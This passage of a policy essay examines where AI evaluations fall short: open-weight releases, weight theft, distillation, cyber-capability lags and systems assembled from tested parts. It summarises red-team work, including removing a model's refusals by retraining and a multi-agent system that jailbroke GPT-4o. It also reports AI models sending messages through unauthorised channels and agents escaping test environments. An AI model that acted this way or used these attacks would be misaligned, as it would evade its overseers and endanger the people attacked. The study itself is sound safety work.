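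*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at the group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations aren't really independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The second criticism applies where a company may go ahead unless a tester finds a problem, but not where the company must first show that its model is safe enough. Developers can't yet show that convincingly for the most capable models.

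A narrower law would avoid much of this trouble. It could guarantee qualified testers enough time and access to models, including internal ones, and let them report confidentially to a regulator when publication would be dangerous. Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up from industries such as food, drugs and transport. A developer might have 60 days to tell the regulator what it had changed because of a finding, or why it had changed nothing, and the tester could then check that response. This would not require an agreed measure of alignment, and each of the 154 unanswered findings would go to a regulator who could demand an answer.

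## What can tests do once a model's weights leave the developer?

A regulator can make a developer repair a model only while the developer controls the copies that people use. Suppose a thief copies the weights of Kestrel's model a week after its release. The filters that held out for 200 hours are separate programs on Kestrel's servers, so the thief can run the model without them. Kestrel's safeguard evaluation was accurate, but it doesn't apply to the thief's copy.

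The capability evaluation still applies to a stolen copy of the model. With its refusals removed, Kestrel's model entered 12 of the 20 simulated networks, so the stolen copy can do at least that much. Tests of what the model tends to do when free to choose apply only until somebody retrains the copy.

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, strangers can run and change the model on machines the developer can't see. The two cases differ in who gets the model and how much warning others have.

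### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. It can't check who its users are, watch for misuse or ban anyone. It also can't take the model back. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

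When a developer can't see how people use its model, its later tests also get worse. OpenAI could build a realistic test of GPT-6 Astra from 54,000 of its own staff's tasks because it had records of them. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with their own copies, so it can't build tests from that use.

Some users weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which retraining a model for harmless purposes damaged its safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. A developer can forbid misuse in its licence, but the licence is hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

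### Testing the published version

Many developers report how often their open-weight models refuse harmful requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a refusal rate of 88.9% for Beam, the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection. The report also includes tests of dangerous abilities and evaluations by outside firms. The refusal rate describes the model as Reflection published it, but anyone with modest skills can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

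The same limit applies to bad results. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

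SaferAI's result shows that Z.ai did very little to stop lazy or impulsive attackers, which is a fair criticism. It shows less about determined attackers, who could have removed the refusals if there had been any. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's full report adds that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

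Claude Opus 4.7's refusals also made it harder for SaferAI to measure what the model could do. Outsiders need the developer's help to test a closed model's full capabilities, but they can test an open model's without anyone's permission.

### How far behind are the open models?

If safeguards don't come with the weights, the danger from an open-weight model depends mostly on what it can do. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models, whose weights stay private.

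The first part of the comparison used 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

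| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest closed model on the 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85) | About $46 | $1.19 |
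| Cost per task that it and its closed rival both always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

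AISI trusts its results on the 70 tasks more than those on the long attacks, because it has only a few simulated networks for the attacks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. The networks also have no defenders. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The costs are based on advertised prices, and the findings apply only to hacking. Each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of 96 tasks, so the smaller budget matters little here.

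Open models' lag can shorten without them catching up in ability if the whole field is moving faster. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7. The midpoint of the 2025 range for the lag, 8 months, is one doubling at the slower rate. The midpoint of the 2026 range, 5.5 months, is about 1.2 doublings at the faster rate. These rough figures suggest that open models were at least as far behind in ability as before.

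AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. The next open-weight model it tested was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a joint assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven.

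Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never gained the ability to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 41 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

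The single success on the long attack matters more than the average. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one complete break-in, and nobody can stop an attacker who has the weights by closing an account. On a real network, though, a few failures might alert the defenders.

A month later, open models improved again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that Z.ai's next model could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and both models could be strong without being equally capable. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable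 open-weight model at hacking, and the gap fits AISI's range. The jump in April doesn't seem to have given defenders any extra time.

### Testing the worst version an attacker could make

Developers can't test every version that people will make of an open-weight model, but they can try to build the most dangerous one themselves before releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

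The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it rarely refused, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to use a web browser to answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and standard attack tools, and held back the hardest puzzles for the final test.

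The biology training worked, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

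The hacking training made almost no difference. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Most of the model's failures came from using time and tools poorly or giving up too early, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once.

OpenAI concluded that the worst version was generally no better than o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level for biology and hacking. It also concluded that people could already download models that were nearly as capable, so publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. The company then released gpt-oss.

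This test was much better than a refusal rate because it measured something close to what a capable attacker would have. It probably still fell short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their harness simple, and GPT-4 Turbo's results had shown how much a better harness can matter. The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and left the other models as they were. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

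The developer of a closed model can retest it when somebody finds a better way to draw out its abilities, and add protections if the results are worse. The developer of an open model has to guess, before releasing the weights, what people will be able to do with them years later. But an old model matters less once stronger ones are available, so most of the danger comes while it is one of the best.

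A worst-case test could also measure how well a model's built-in protections survive retraining. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues report better results elsewhere from removing whole areas of science. They doubt that any protection can survive unlimited retraining, and hope only to make the retraining expensive. It's hard to see what data a developer could remove to stop a model from exploiting software flaws without also stopping it from finding and fixing them.

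### When a test can still change the outcome

Some developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights, which gives testers a last chance to influence the decision to publish. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings four days before that deadline, including that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Nothing obliged Moonshot to wait, and TechInformed confirms that the company then published the weights.

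On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners had access during that time. The wait gave those partners some notice, but it didn't produce strong safeguards. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker with the weights could have removed even perfect refusals, so the two weeks would have mattered most if Z.ai had been willing to cancel the release over a bad result.

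### How small steps add up

The part of OpenAI's argument that compares a new model with those already available is sound for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. But the same reasoning leads to a different result when every developer uses it in turn.

Suppose the best open model can break into 20% of Kestrel's simulated networks, and every developer follows a rule that a new open model may raise that rate by at most five percentage points. After eight releases that each add five points, the best open model can break into 60% without anyone having broken the rule. Each developer compared its model only with the previous one, and nobody assessed whether the total increase was acceptable.

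Imprecise tests make such steps even easier to defend, because a developer that uses them will find fewer significant increases. In a test on 20 networks, a five-point increase comes from a single network and could easily be luck. Wallace and colleagues had margins of error of several percentage points on some of their tests, and they described some differences from existing open models as "within noise".

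The steps can come only a month apart, as they did in the summer of 2026. On the 41 browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, with credit for partial progress. GLM-5.3 followed in August. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could each have pointed to an open model from the month before, whether or not they made OpenAI's argument.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels of risk without any one large jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk too. A developer could set a ceiling and keep a model closed if its worst version exceeded that ceiling, regardless of which models were already available. With a ceiling of 50% in the example, the seventh release, at 55%, would have stayed private.

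A ceiling works only if every developer keeps to it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Once that happens, the relative argument holds again for every other developer, from a higher starting point. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss for relying on a shifting baseline and on the company's own framework, without outside oversight. Outside reviewers did change how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but OpenAI made the decision. Within weeks, according to the article, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

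The absolute half of OpenAI's argument, which depended on gpt-oss being no better than a closed model below the "High" level, will probably fail first. Closed models have since gone well past that level, and as open models follow, their developers will be able to argue only from the comparison with other open models.

### What openness gives back

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have to send their data to its developer. They can adapt the model to their work, pay only for computing, and trust that nobody will change or withdraw it. Özcan and colleagues add that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they might otherwise not have.

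Open weights also make models easier to test. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and METR couldn't probe the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can study the internals of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, for as long as they like and publish the results without Z.ai's approval. For this reason, much of what researchers know about evaluation awareness, including the results of experiments that compared models' written answers with their internal activity, comes from open-weight models.

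Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and few hospitals have such staff.

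Closed models can be misused too. FAR.AI found a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that cost $58, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed models to plan attacks. But the developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can fix a jailbreak or ban a militant's account. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, not just open ones.

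### Does the lag give defenders enough time?

AISI describes the lag between closed and downloadable models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download equally capable ones. Anthropic tried to use this time by initially giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

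That helps, but after a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Suppose that every repair were ready on the first day, and that water companies each installed updates once a year, on dates spread evenly over the year. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, between 33% and 58% of them would install the repairs before an open model caught up. With the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months, it would have been between 50% and 83%. The rest would still be unprotected when attackers could use the open model to look for the same flaws.

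The time therefore helps large software companies and organisations that update automatically the most, and those with old equipment and few staff the least. Defenders can start using it only when they get access, and attackers who can jailbreak a closed model don't have to wait for an open one. AISI measured the lag only for hacking. A software repair can reach millions of machines in a day, but preparing for a new biological threat may require vaccines, equipment and trained people. Nobody has shown that a few months would be enough for that.

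### When the weights are stolen

Theft can eliminate the lag, because the thief gets the closed model itself. Rivals can also train a weaker imitation on a model's answers, but this doesn't give them the original weights.

RAND, in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, defined five security levels by the strongest attack that each should probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers | Roughly what they can spend on the theft |
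|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest priorities | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

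RAND considered the fifth level out of reach for now. A developer can't keep the weights locked away, because the model works only while they are loaded into many chips. Those chips come from a long supply chain that a state could tamper with. Researchers need to work with the model, and customers need to reach it over the internet, so every connection and every employee is a possible way in. Cutting the connections would make theft harder, but it would also slow research and make the model difficult to sell. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of doubts that this kind of security could be reached in time.

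Some measures slow theft without preventing it. A model the size of Beam, with about 500 billion parameters, takes up roughly 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If a developer limited the data leaving its systems to one megabyte a second, copying the weights would take almost six days, which would give its security team time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and a thief could compress the weights or hide them in ordinary traffic.

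A developer that has never detected a theft can't be sure its weights are safe, because a skilled thief may have gone unnoticed. Similarly, a tester can't be sure that a model that failed a task is incapable of it. An open release is at least public, so governments can test the model and warn people. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so most criminals wouldn't get it, but defenders wouldn't know they had to prepare.

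Developers' most convincing argument about misuse is that attackers will get less out of a model than testers, who have better access to it. This is also the argument that theft weakens most, because attackers who have the weights can do everything the testers did. They can also keep trying for years, with harnesses that didn't exist at the time of the tests.

This argument relies on secure weights and skilled testers, which are also likely to fail together. A developer at the third level can probably keep out criminal gangs, so a successful thief is more likely to be a state. States are also the attackers most likely to have experts who can get more out of a model than the developer's testers did. The chance of theft and the chance that the thief outdoes the testers are therefore not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately and multiply them.

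Worst-case testing can still help a developer decide how much to spend on security. Kestrel could train its model to attack water companies, as OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking, to see what a thief would gain. OpenAI could respond to a bad result by not publishing the weights, but that wouldn't protect Kestrel from theft. Kestrel could only improve its security, delete the weights, or not train a model it couldn't protect. Comparing its model with those already available to download wouldn't reassure it much, because the models most worth stealing are more capable than those.

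## Which dangerous systems does a developer's testing never reach?

Suppose nobody steals Kestrel's weights, its tests are accurate, and it never releases a model it can't control. The water company in its threat model is still exposed to every other capable system in the world, including systems nobody has tested.

How much one careful developer helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its model with serious consequences. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If Kestrel, one of the five, reduces its own chance to zero, the total falls to 7.8%, about four fifths of what it was.

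With misuse, even Kestrel's share may remain, because attackers can choose which model to use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that attackers in a public contest in November 2026 got past the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3% of attempts and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4%. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker needs an average of about 333 attempts against the first model and nine against the second.

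Karnofsky concludes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it isn't good for responsible developers to slow down alone when others won't. His case is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Slowing down alone may do little to prevent misuse, but a developer that goes ahead adds its own chance of causing an accident to everyone else's.

### Developers that publish little or no testing

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. For risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each got an F. None of those four had published a safety framework, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

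An F means evidence is missing, not that a model is dangerous, and a company may test without publishing the results. The institute also has a point of view, and elsewhere in the index it counts whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Endorsement doesn't affect the risk assessment grades, however, and anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

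China's binding national rules require security assessments before a service launches, and regulators can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard there explicitly deals with the risks of the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. Mistral came last in the index, although it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest testing law. The European Commission could not yet impose fines when the institute gathered its evidence.

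Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Outsiders can also test any model they can use, whatever its developer publishes. Gray Swan has tested 78 models and keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. But outsiders can't test the models these companies use only internally. METR's assessment of internal AI agents in early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies with the best grades.

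### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of the abilities of another company's model without access to its weights. In "distillation", it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

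In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven labs in China. That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation.

Safeguard evaluations use dangerous requests, so they don't measure how easily a rival can copy a model. Most requests in the campaigns to copy Claude looked like ordinary work. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A filter that blocked every request for help with a weapon would have let that prompt through. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

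Anthropic expects copied models to lose the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because classifiers are separate programs and a company that wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals, but it is a prediction, not a measurement. CAISI found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 will help with exploits. Both findings fit the prediction, but they would also fit a developer that copied nothing and never added strong safeguards.

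People disagree more about how much the copying helps. The American agencies describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it clearly contributed to that model but was far from the only factor, since Moonshot had also built an unusually large model. OpenAI's president at first said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's commerce ministry called the American government's allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation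 claims, vows countermeasures*.

None of the accusers is neutral, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports. Its best evidence is that its own researchers got significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which shows that copying can work well. Measuring how much copying contributed to Kimi K3 would require training the model again without the copied answers, and only Moonshot could do that.

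### Models built for one job

A biological design tool is a model trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. A scientist describes a property, such as binding to a particular nerve receptor, and the tool proposes molecules that might have it. The usual safety tests suit such a tool poorly because it may not be able to answer questions or use a computer. Users also don't have to state their purpose, so the tool can't refuse a harmful one. University laboratories build many of these tools and have no reason to write a frontier safety framework.

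Anthropic's September report describes a researcher who used Claude to catalogue toxins from venomous animals, then built a system that generated new ones with chosen properties. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. But some of the starting molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis, so the same system could have designed poisons. Anthropic's biological filters hardly interfered, because it had designed them to keep beginners from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules. Anthropic eventually banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region.

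The report gives no sign that anyone made a harmful toxin, but the researcher has a design system that Anthropic didn't test and that may now work without Claude. Anthropic's remedy is to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. This would make such systems harder to build with Claude but would not affect those that already exist.

### Models too small for the law

The size thresholds in California's and the European Union's laws, 10^26 and 10^25 training operations, leave out many models. A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 1.2 billion parameters would therefore need about 7 × 10^23 operations even if it were trained on 100 trillion tokens, well below both thresholds.

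Much larger models can stay below them too. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Training a model of that size would take about 6 × 10^24 operations if it used a tenth of its parameters for each token and learned from 30 trillion tokens (assumed figures, not Z.ai's). Models can also improve substantially without getting bigger. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvements came from later training. With those improvements, Z.ai went from a model that stalled partway through a simulated attack to one that Anthropic's researchers judged able to build complete exploits.

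Legislators have decent reasons for using size thresholds. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and a much lower threshold would cover students and small research groups. A law based on a model's abilities would fit the danger better, but a developer would have to test its model before knowing whether the law required testing.

### Systems assembled from tested parts

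Other people can put a tested model into a set-up its developer never tried, such as by giving it tools, connecting it to other models, or letting it act on a company's network. They can also split harmful work among several models that each pass their own tests.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on assembled systems. Both used a small open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters that runs on a consumer computer.

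In the first experiment, five copies of the small model worked together to jailbreak GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy used a different approach, and all five shared a memory of what had worked. Over 15 rounds, the system combined and altered its most successful attacks. In each round, every copy tried three harmful requests on each target, for a total of 225 attacks per target. Claude judged GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One of the researchers then read every answer that the AI judge had counted as a success to decide whether it contained usable instructions for causing harm.

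| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the AI judge | 137 of 225 (60.9%) | 90 of 225 (40.0%) |
| Usable harmful answers according to the researcher | 103 of 225 (45.8%) | 0 |
| Harmful answers according to two automated graders with a published rubric | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |

The AI judges scored Claude Sonnet 4 as failing about two thirds as often as GPT-4o, but the researcher found no usable harmful answers from Claude. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had often marked Claude's neatly organised refusals as successful attacks. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without seeing this difference between them.

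The exact rates are uncertain because only one person read the answers and nobody recorded the individual decisions, but the automated graders' results do support the gap between the two models. The judges' mistakes also affected the attacks. Over the 15 rounds, the measured success rate against Claude rose from 6.7% to 46.7% without producing any usable answers, so the system was learning to get answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. Some of its apparent progress against GPT-4o, from 33.3% to 73.3%, may have the same cause.

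For the second experiment, Riegler and colleagues wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it. They combined the small model with conventional tools. One searched the code for suspicious patterns, another fed the program inputs the researchers had prepared to make it crash, and a third reported memory errors as the program ran. The whole system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and wrote no inputs that triggered a flaw.

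The system's score of nine out of nine is weak evidence that a harness makes a small model dangerous. The researchers had improved the system over five versions against the same nine flaws. The model was credited with only one find, and another component had already found that flaw. The conventional tools could probably have found all nine without a language model.

AgentFlow, a research system that Riegler and colleagues describe, is better evidence that a harness can matter this much. Its developers compared published harnesses that all used the same strong model, and success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. They then had a program search for better harnesses for an open-weight model. With these, the model found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them.

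A similar confusion between a model and the way people use it affected policy in June 2026. The US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards.

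### Who should test the assembled system?

Riegler and colleagues think the duty should fall on whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do. For an assembled system, that is often the person who built the harness. Other European law already works similarly. For example, a manufacturer that builds free software into a product is responsible for the security of the whole product.

The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly cover the builder of a harness. It assigns duties to those who provide, deploy, distribute or import AI systems, and someone who builds a harness for internal use may do none of these. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a harness uses no training compute, so it doesn't trigger those duties.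 Another company could even have trained GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without taking them on, if the extra training had used less than about a third of the original compute.

Riegler and colleagues agree that criminals won't test their systems or report the results. They say the duty they propose is meant for evaluators, buyers and companies that publish or rely on measurements of ability. The proposal would therefore give regulators better measurements without stopping an attacker, and Riegler and colleagues still want developers to restrict access to the most dangerous models.

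It would be most useful between those extremes, for businesses that build products from other companies' models. If a water company gave Kestrel's model control of its pumps, Kestrel couldn't test that arrangement because the water company, not Kestrel, would know what the pumps do and who can override them. Kestrel could help by publishing its scores as lower bounds, along with the tools and budget used to get each one, as Riegler and colleagues also recommend.

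### Harms that no single model causes

Some harms appear only when many systems act together. During the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels. Suppose an agent working alone finds a way out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs. A tester who runs it 100 times will probably never see it get out. If 1,000 such agents run at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the way out, and if they can leave each other messages, the rest can follow. A test of one agent can't show this, because it has no other agents to exchange messages with.

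Testers could run many agents together in a simulation. But the agents that interact in deployment may come from different developers, and no developer can test its model against everyone else's.

Other harms come from the way a society uses AI. Bengio and colleagues separate these "systemic risks" from malicious use and malfunctions, and discuss effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Suppose every water company in a country replaces its engineers with the same well-tested model. After ten years, few people remember how to run the pumps by hand, and a single outage can stop them all. Kestrel's evaluation would give that model the same score whether one company or every company relied on it.

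A good test result can increase job losses, since employers have more reason to replace staff with a model that works reliably. Evaluations were never meant to predict unemployment, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure. They also don't measure how dependent water companies have become on AI. A government that wants to know has to ask the companies, or make them run the pumps without AI for a day.

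### Can tests of the best models warn about the rest?

Supporters of evaluations have a good reply to much of this. The most capable models mostly come from companies that test them. If those models reach each dangerous ability first, testing them gives everyone early warning of what less careful developers' models will be able to do.

The events of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over 18 weeks later. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its warning to launch an effort of more than $100 million to secure important software. Similar lags are common. Just Security puts the average gap between leading American and Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability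 to an American model released six months earlier.

An early warning helps only if the tested system is ahead of others, its developer shares the result, and other people use the time to prepare. A lead over Chinese developers doesn't guarantee a lead over everyone. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Riegler and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It completed the institute's long simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. OpenAI tests its models and restricts their use. If a developer that did neither had been equally close behind, the world would have had about three weeks to prepare.

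A specialised model, such as a design tool trained on proteins, may become dangerous at its one task before any general model does, and developers would get no warning of this from testing Claude or GPT.

Tests of leading models are also better evidence of other models' abilities than of their behaviour. If one model can break into a network, others will probably be able to do so soon. But whether a model attacks strangers without being told to depends on how its developer trained it, so good behaviour in Claude is no evidence that DeepSeek's next model will behave well. Bad behaviour in one model is still a reason to check the others, because researchers who replayed the AI Security Institute's incident got similar results from several companies' models.

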